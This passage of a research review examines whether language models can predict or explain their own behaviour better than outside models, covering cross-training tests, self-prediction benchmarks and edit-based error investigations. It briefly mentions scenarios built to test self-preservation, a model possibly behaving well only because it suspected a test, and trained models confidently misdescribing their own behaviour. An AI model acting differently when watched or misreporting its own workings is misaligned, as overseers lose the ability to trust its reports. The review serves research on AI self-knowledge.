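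Kadavath and colleagues used a version of this test to compare two models on trivia questions that only one answered correctly, and found a small model-specific signal. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, applied the idea to probes on the activations of Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each probe predicted whether one model would answer a question correctly, using activations from either that model or another as it read the question.

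On the full test sets, a model's own activations usually predicted its success no better than another model's activations did. The models agreed on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems, so signs that one model would succeed also helped predict whether another would. When Ashuach and colleagues scored the same probes only on questions where the two models differed, a model's own activations had a small advantage on factual questions but none in mathematics. They suggest that factual success depends on what a particular model has memorised, while the difficulty of a mathematics problem depends more on its structure.

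The advantage on factual questions was very small. In a later comparison that added Qwen3-32B, a model's own activations raised AUROC by 0.015 to 0.034 on two of the three factual datasets. The published figures imply an AUROC of about 0.49 to 0.57 on these questions, averaged over the network's layers, so even the better probes were close to chance.

The method may also exaggerate the advantage. The probes were trained on all the questions, where a sign that one model will succeed usually means the other will too. On the questions where the models differ, the same sign leads to the wrong prediction, which puts a probe on the other model's activations at a particular disadvantage. Ashuach and colleagues argue that a general shift towards harder questions can't explain the result, because it should have affected both kinds of probe equally. That argument doesn't rule out this reversal, which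 affects them unequally.

The choice of questions also matters. Ashuach and colleagues used one answer from each model, so some disagreements may be due mostly to chance. If two models each have a 50% chance of solving a problem, one will succeed and the other fail half the time. A stricter test would keep only problems that one model solves in at least seven of eight attempts and the other solves in at most one. The same two models would meet this standard by chance on only about one problem in 400.

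The probe results don't show whether a model can report what its activations contain, or whether RLVR can teach it to. The Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B models trained by Yang and colleagues would be a natural pair for testing this, because they could solve almost the same share of the mathematics problems. If the models had learned only which problems are generally hard, their SELF-SOLVE and DELEGATE choices would be no better than chance, on average, at identifying which model could solve a problem that only one of them could solve.

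## Does a model predict its own behaviour better than another model can?

Yang and colleagues' comparison with OLMoE could not show that the Qwen3 models have privileged access, meaning information about themselves that no outsider could use. An outsider that had studied the Qwen3 models' results might have predicted their behaviour just as well. The standard test accounts for this by training the target model to predict its own behaviour and training a second model on the same data about the target. If the target still predicts itself better than this cross-trained model does, it may be using information that isn't in the data.

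In the best-known experiment of this kind, the target model predicted its own behaviour clearly better than another model did. Later tests on broader and more practical questions have given mixed results, and several found no advantage.

### The cross-training test

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Looking Inward*, ran the test on GPT-4o, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 70B. Each question contained a prompt and asked about one property of the answer the model would give to it. For example, a question might give the start of a number sequence and ask whether the model's next number would be even. Asking for a property prevents a shortcut, since a model asked for its whole answer could simply respond to the prompt. The models had to predict without writing out their reasoning. The researchers found the correct answer by running the target model on the prompt in a separate conversation.

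Supervised training used 30,000 examples from six datasets, and the test used six others. The table gives average accuracy for one pair of models.

| Target | Target's predictions before training | Target's predictions after training | Predictions by the cross-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.6% | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |
| Llama 70B | 26.4% | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |

Each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model could predict it, by about 15 points on average. This can't be explained by one model being a better predictor in general, because that model would then have predicted both models' behaviour better. GPT-3.5's advantage was only 0.8 points, so the effect is not universal.

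A shortage of data doesn't seem to explain it either. GPT-4o's accuracy levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 training examples of Llama's behaviour.

The target also predicted how its answers would vary more accurately than the cross-trained model did, even though the training examples contained only its most likely answer to each prompt. When the task was to continue lists of animals, the average error in Llama 70B's predicted probabilities fell from 23.0 before training to 8.7 after it, compared with 21.3 for the cross-trained model. The improvement was smaller for other properties of Llama's answers.

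Binder and colleagues also tested whether a model's predictions change when its behaviour does. They took the GPT-4o model that had learned to predict itself and fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These examples included no questions about GPT-4o's own behaviour. On new prompts where GPT-4o's behaviour had changed, its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. For questions about the ethical stance of its choice, the figures were 76% and 24%. They call this indirect evidence, since the fine-tuning examples were unlikely to reveal every change in behaviour on other prompts.

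They suggest that the model predicts itself by "self-simulation". Asked for the second character of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount", it might internally compute that it would continue with "Fuji", and then that the second character is "u". This would explain why the trained models struggled to predict properties of longer outputs, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. Training also did not consistently improve performance on tests of self-knowledge that were less similar to the training tasks, including one that required copies of a model to coordinate with each other.

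None of this training concerned failure. A model can predict that it would choose option B without identifying B as wrong. The closest precedent for self-diagnosis is an experiment by Kadavath and colleagues. Binder and colleagues cite it as some evidence that a model is better calibrated about its own knowledge than a second model trained on the same data.

### Is the target just the most similar model?

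A target model may predict its own behaviour better than another model can because no other model is as similar to it. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises the related objection that differences in two models' training data, or in which patterns they learn more readily, may let one predict its own outputs better without any introspection. Lindsey cites critics who found that models predict similar models better than dissimilar ones, and that the target's advantage was no larger than this trend would suggest.

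A made-up example shows how to test whether similarity explains the target's advantage in predicting itself. Suppose one cross-trained model normally gives the same answers as the target on 70% of prompts and predicts the target's behaviour with 42% accuracy, while another agrees with it on 85% of prompts and reaches 45%. Accuracy rises by three points for every 15 points of agreement, so the target, which always agrees with itself, should reach 48% if similarity explains its whole advantage. If it reaches 55% instead, similarity leaves seven points unexplained. Pairing GPT-4o with Llama 70B can't show whether similarity explains the whole advantage, because the two models come from different developers and may have little in common.

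Lindsey accepts that a model can model itself better than other models can, and attributes this to its privileged access to the concepts it has learned. On this view, the advantage is real even though it comes from the similarity between the predictor and the model it predicts. But Lindsey doesn't think the results show that a model has any explicit awareness of how it processes information.

### A stricter standard

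Comsa and Shanahan require only a suitable causal connection between a model's internal state and its report for the report to count as introspection. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) responds with a stricter definition. A process counts as introspection only if it gives information about the model's internal states more reliably than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. Song and colleagues compare meeting the weaker requirement to a patient reporting a fever after being shown a thermometer reading taken while they slept. The report is correct and the fever caused the reading, but anyone else could have read the thermometer.

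Comsa and Shanahan described a model that wrote a sentence and then correctly judged whether its sampling temperature was high or low. Song and colleagues repeated this with two GPT and two Gemini models at 21 temperatures between 0 and 2, but asked for factual, ordinary or "crazy" sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game). All four models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, regardless of the actual temperature.

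In a second experiment, other models judged the temperature from the prompt and the sentence. The model that had written the sentence did no better than the other models, and neither did better than chance.

That result is good evidence that the original reports came from the style of the text. It is weaker evidence about privileged access in general, because no model in the comparison could do the task. Temperature is also unusually hard for a model to report. It changes the output probabilities after the network has computed them, so the model can detect it only through the sampled words.

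A useful test of self-assessment is whether a model predicts its own behaviour better than an outsider can. The outsider could be a cross-trained language model, but a predictor that needs less compute may also do well. For example, a model that predicts which factual questions it will get right would have to beat a classifier that sees only the question, like the one Seo and colleagues trained.

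An outsider could also run the target model. Under a strict reading of privileged self-access, this would seem to rule out Binder and colleagues' short-answer tasks as evidence, since a third party can give the model the prompt and look at the second character of its answer. Song and colleagues nevertheless cite that study as evidence of privileged self-access. Predicting failure takes more than running the model, because someone still has to work out whether the answer is right.

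### Nine questions about a model's behaviour

Zeng and colleagues tested a wider range of self-predictions, which they call self-modelling. Their benchmark has nine types of question and uses problems from mathematics, programming, safety and fairness.

| Question to the model | Form of the answer |
|---|---|
| Will this edit to the prompt change your answer? | Yes or no |
| How likely is this edit to change your answer? | Probability |
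| Which of three edits is most likely to change your answer? | Choice |
| Which part of the prompt would affect your output most if removed? | Choice |
| What edit would change your answer? | Free text |
| What will your full output be? | Free text |
| How likely is your output to contain a certain feature? | Probability |
| How likely are you to answer this correctly? | Probability |
| What was your confidence in the answer to this prompt? | Probability |

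Only the question about answering correctly requires a direct prediction of failure. The questions about edits are still relevant to diagnosis, because explaining an error means saying what would have prevented it.

Even the strongest models made simple mistakes when predicting how edits to a prompt would change their responses. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly predicted that a false note would not change their answers to the arithmetic problem described earlier. Claude Opus 4.7 made a similar mistake on a programming task. When asked for a function that returns the largest item in a list, it wrote an explicit loop in two of five attempts. When the prompt also asked it to introduce variables named "for_", "while_" and "range_", it wrote a loop every time. It had predicted no change because it expected to add the variables without using them.

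In another example, Claude gave a 92% chance that its code would use at least one of a long list of built-in functions, including "max", but only one of five attempts did. Claude had noticed that it could track the maximum by hand, but wrongly treated this as the unusual choice. Its explanation described what programmers commonly do rather than what it did.

General ability did not determine the ranking. When predicting whether an edit would change the answer, some smaller models scored higher relative to a base-rate predictor than several of the strongest models did.

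### Reinforcement learning for self-prediction

Zeng and colleagues also used RL to train models to make these predictions. They drew on roughly 100 datasets, none of which appeared in the benchmark. For each problem, another language model proposed edits meant either to change the target's answer or to leave it unchanged. The target then answered the original and edited prompts several times. If an edit did not have the intended effect, the other model revised it or the researchers discarded it. The labels are based on what the target did, so they don't depend on anyone's opinion about what should affect its answers.

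A prediction earned between 0 and 1 for accuracy, plus 0.5 for correct formatting, so a well-formatted yes-or-no prediction earned 1.5 if right and 0.5 if wrong. Most labels came from the model before training. Updating them as the model changed did not significantly change the results, which suggests that the original labels had not gone badly out of date.

Training on all the question types together raised average skill for Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, and also helped Qwen3 models with 4 and 32 billion parameters. The gains held on the benchmark's four sources of problems, so the models had not just memorised particular prompts.

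A model can gain skill just by learning its overall success rate, without getting better at predicting individual cases. Some of the improvement from RL could similarly come from models learning how often their answers change.

When Llama-3.1-8B trained on one type of question, it often improved on others, but the gains depended heavily on which type it had practised. After supervised fine-tuning on the same data, the models' performance collapsed outside the questions they had trained on, and adding RL did not restore it.

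Another kind of training used longer conversations, in which the target talked with a simulated user in situations designed to test behaviours such as self-preservation. A language model scored the target's behaviour from 1 to 10. The target then learned to predict the score it would have received if something earlier in the conversation had been different. This training improved Llama and GPT-OSS on the ordinary benchmark but made Qwen3-8B worse.

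### No consistent advantage for the target

To test whether models have privileged access to their own behaviour, Zeng and colleagues trained them to predict how likely an edit was to change an answer, then had them predict both their own behaviour and each other's. The trained Qwen model predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama did. Between Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, however, the model being predicted had an advantage. Zeng and colleagues conclude that general ability matters at least as much as whether a model is predicting itself, and that their results don't consistently show privileged access.

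Qwen's success at predicting Llama doesn't rule out privileged access in Llama, because Qwen may be a better predictor in general. Suppose the scores were as follows.

| Predictor | Llama's behaviour | Qwen's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 60 | 55 |
| Qwen | 62 | 63 |

Qwen is better at predicting both targets, but its lead is eight points when it predicts itself and only two when it predicts Llama. The average advantage from predicting oneself is

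[(60 + 63) − (62 + 55)] / 2 = 3 points

This calculation cancels out general differences in skill between the two predictors and differences in how predictable the two targets are. It would be a fairer summary than asking whether each model predicts its own behaviour better than the other model does. A positive result could still come from similarity, as with Binder and colleagues' models.

The comparison also tested predictions about the effects of edits, not about whether the original answer was correct. A model could be better than another model at predicting its own failures but no better at predicting the effects of edits, or the reverse.

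### What caused the error?

The edits in Zeng and colleagues' benchmark came first, and the researchers then measured their effects. CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), from Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, starts from something odd that a model has done and uses edits to find out what drove it:

1. The target answers tens of thousands of prompts, 30 times each. Most of the prompts come from real users.
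2. An investigator, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the answers and picks out an unexpected behaviour.
3. The investigator runs 5 to 15 experiments. In each one it edits the prompt, samples new answers and measures how often the behaviour now occurs.
4. A separate judge assesses how well the experiments support the proposed explanation.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B described a short function called randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by "max", rounds down and adds "min". With inputs of 10 and 2, the result can be any whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave a wrong range, such as 2 to 9, in 26 of 30 answers. When the investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b" without changing the calculation, only one of 30 answers was wrong, so Gemma's error depended on the names.

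Further edits narrowed down the cause. Gemma was wrong about 57% of the time when the names were "upper" and "lower", which also suggest limits. Renaming only "max" cut the error rate to about 17%, and renaming only "min" cut it to about 7%, so the error depended mainly on the two names appearing together. The investigator also ruled out the surrounding code as the cause, because Gemma was wrong 93% of the time when it saw the function alone. Adding a comment that explained what the inputs actually did lowered the error rate only to 73%.

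This explanation is much closer to a diagnosis than a correct answer of DELEGATE is, because it identifies a specific cause and predicts what will prevent the error. But the investigator made the diagnosis, using experiments that Gemma did not help design. The explanation also describes only Gemma's behaviour, not how the names affected its internal computation. Karvonen and colleagues treat only the measured effects of the edits as reliable labels, because a written explanation may be partly wrong or miss an important cause.

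### Training models on these experiments

Karvonen and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B to predict the experiments' results. After one of the model's own answers, they presented a proposed edit and asked whether the edit would change a particular behaviour. The right answer was "Yes" if the edit had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points and "No" if it had changed it by at most 15. The "No" cases were hard to dismiss because the investigator had considered each edit promising enough to try.

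The training used supervised fine-tuning, not RL, with 36,824 examples for the smaller model and 40,368 for the larger one. Both models improved on new investigations, including some with prompts from a different source. They also improved on two tests with planted hints, which the training had not targeted. In one test, users gave their own opinion before asking whether somebody had behaved badly. In the other, exam questions came with cues such as a professor's supposed answer. The model had to say whether it would have answered differently without the hint. The table gives accuracy calculated from the published error rates, and guessing would score 50%.

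| Target and test | Before training | After training | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion | 50% | 87% | 78% |
| Qwen3-8B, exam cues | 50% | 65% | 83% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, user's opinion | 50% | 56% | 65% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, exam cues | 59% | 72% | 80% |

Claude saw the same conversation and answered the same question about the Qwen model. It had no training on Qwen's behaviour, but it beat the trained model in three of the four tests. On the new investigations, both trained models had an AUROC within 0.03 of Claude's. A capable reader can apparently see much of what a model needs to predict these effects.

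The models did less well when asked for explanations in their own words. After separate training on the investigators' explanations, the larger model's accuracy in judging whether a hint was to blame rose from 59% to 68%, but the smaller model did not improve. On new investigations, the trained models' explanations helped weak models predict the effects of edits but misled strong ones, because the trained models confidently described specific effects that were often wrong.

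### Self-trained and cross-trained models

Qwen3-8B's advantage over Claude on the user-opinion test could have come from its training data, so Karvonen and colleagues also ran the cross-training test. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on 23,944 examples about Qwen, and trained both again on the same number about Llama. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did.

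This counts against privileged access because the target had everything the outsider had, including the same examples and conversation. If it also had useful internal information and could apply it, it should have been more accurate. The result does not prove that the target lacked such information, because the training may have failed to teach the target to use it.

Karvonen and colleagues are unsure how general the result is. They cite a study by Belinda Li and colleagues that found privileged access in tests with planted hints, using the same pair of models. They also report that Binder and colleagues found none in a hint test with GPT-4o and Llama 70B, although Binder's main experiment had shown an advantage. The effect may be fragile. Possibly, too, a model has to learn its general tendencies before it can learn to use any private information, and 23,944 examples were too few for such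 varied behaviour.

Researchers have also had trouble extracting the information from activations. Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 three tools for interpreting Gemma's activations, including one that describes them in words. Claude predicted the effects of edits with an AUROC of 0.814 without the tools and between 0.808 and 0.812 with them. The tools often showed that Gemma was representing both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never that one caused the other. Either activations don't contain that information in a usable form or current tools can't extract it.

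Training a model to describe its behaviour can change that behaviour. In a preliminary experiment, Karvonen and colleagues added a penalty for drifting from the original model. The penalty kept Qwen3-8B's ordinary answers almost unchanged, so the training labels still matched its behaviour, but did not improve its predictions.

### Evidence from records and explanations

A model's past results can help predict its behaviour, but another model may make better predictions from them. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) had models predict how often they would show certain behaviours. When the models had only an abstract description of the behaviour, their predictions had an average correlation of 0.04 with the measured rates. Adding a record of the model's past behaviour raised this to 0.19. When Claude Sonnet 4 predicted the model's behaviour from the same record, the correlation was 0.28. Claude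 may have been better at interpreting records in general, but the models also did no better with their own history than with another model's.

The best evidence that models do have an advantage comes from their explanations of their own behaviour. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether explanations of a model's behaviour helped other models predict what it would do. The model's own explanations helped more than those by models from other families, even when those models were stronger. The result also held for the Gemma 3 family, which does not reason before answering. Its advantage therefore can't come from reasoning that the other models can't see, as a reasoning model's could.

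This differs from CHIVE in the information the outsider has. The outside explainers saw only inputs and outputs, and were not trained on thousands of examples of the target's behaviour. A model may well describe itself more accurately than an outsider without that training, but no more accurately than one with it. Similarity between the explainer and the target could also contribute, since a model tends to give reasons that fit the choices it is inclined to make.

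### Two conditions for introspection

Even if a model predicted its own behaviour better than every outsider, that would not show how it arrived at its report. Singh and colleagues argue that a test of introspection must meet two conditions, privileged access and second-order computation. Privileged access, for them, means that nobody could succeed using only the input. Second-order computation means that the report comes from an internal representation of another internal representation. For example, "The next word is Fuji" is first-order, while "I'm guessing that the next word is Fuji" is second-order.

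Singh and colleagues applied the first condition to an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues, in which Llama-3.1-8B appeared to report on its own activations. Ji-An's team had sorted sentences into two groups according to the model's activations, shown the model some examples with their group labels, and asked it to label new sentences. Singh's team trained simple classifiers on the model's initial word vectors, which carry no information from its later processing. The classifiers did as well as the model or better, so the words were enough to predict the labels, even though the labels were based on activations.

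In a second control, the researchers based the labels on an arbitrary direction in the activations that had little connection with the sentences' meaning. The model's accuracy fell close to what it would have scored by always choosing the more common label. This shows that the original task did not require access to the model's activations. The model may still have such access, since an arbitrary pattern may be hard to learn from a few examples.

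Another study tested whether models could tell how strongly their activations favoured a known fact, such as Paris being the capital of France, over a false claim in the prompt, such as Rome being the capital. When choosing between three levels, Llama 70B was right 46% of the time for the true fact and 54% for the false claim. Classifiers given only the initial vectors for "France" and "Rome" scored 50% and 55%. Singh and colleagues suspect that the correct level depends largely on how common the names are.

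The second condition is harder to test because a model can produce the same report with or without representing anything about itself. A program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the total size of its activations passes a threshold could be very accurate without any such representation. Similarly, a model could choose DELEGATE whenever its evidence for any particular answer is weak, without representing that the evidence is weak. Singh and colleagues think Binder and colleagues' result is compatible with the first condition but does not establish the second, because a model that simulates its own answer is only doing its ordinary computation early.

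Researchers would need to find cases where the two accounts predict different reports, and then look inside the model for a separate process that monitors the first. They get a different kind of evidence when they alter a model's activations and ask it to notice the change. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) found in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* that a simple classifier could locate such alterations, so a model may not need broad access to its own computation to report them.

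### When does the source matter?

A diagnosis can reasonably be judged on accuracy alone. Zeng and colleagues take this view in their benchmark, where a correct prediction counts whether it comes from internal access, clues in the prompt or general knowledge about language models.

Privileged access matters more when somebody has to choose between asking the model and asking an outsider. If the outsider is just as accurate and no more expensive, the model's own report adds little, and Song and colleagues see no practical difference between that kind of self-report and an external evaluator. People can also still use an independent evaluator when they have reason to doubt the model's honesty. If the model is more accurate than any affordable outsider, its report is useful, and developers have a reason to train the model to report on itself.

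A model's advantage in predicting itself would be most valuable on unfamiliar tasks, because an outside predictor learns from the target's past results and a new kind of task has none. Seo and colleagues found that a probe on Llama's own activations held up better on new domains than a classifier that saw only the question. If a model could report what such a probe detects, it might warn users about failures that nobody had yet recorded. But the advantage is also least certain on unfamiliar tasks. The models that Binder and colleagues trained had the clearest advantage, yet they did not consistently do better on unfamiliar kinds of self-knowledge test.

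A similar problem arises when developers update a model. Another model trained on the old version's behaviour has to learn how the new version behaves. If the updated model has privileged access to its own behaviour, it could adjust its predictions immediately, as GPT-4o partly did in the changed-behaviour experiment.

The source also matters when researchers can't check the report by experiment. Anyone who can run Gemma can rename the inputs to randomNum and see whether the error disappears, but it is harder to check whether a model behaved well because it suspected a test and never mentioned it. Karvonen and colleagues point out that self-explanations are most valuable in such cases, where users would have to decide whether to trust them based on how well the model had explained behaviour that researchers could check.

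A cross-training test would be fairly simple to run for the failures that Yang and colleagues studied. Researchers could use RL to train Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B separately on each model's capability labels, then test the four trained versions on a subject that none of them had practised assessing. If each model still predicted its own failures better than the other model did, after allowing for their general skill as predictors, it would have learned something about itself from the training that it could not have learned from the labels alone.
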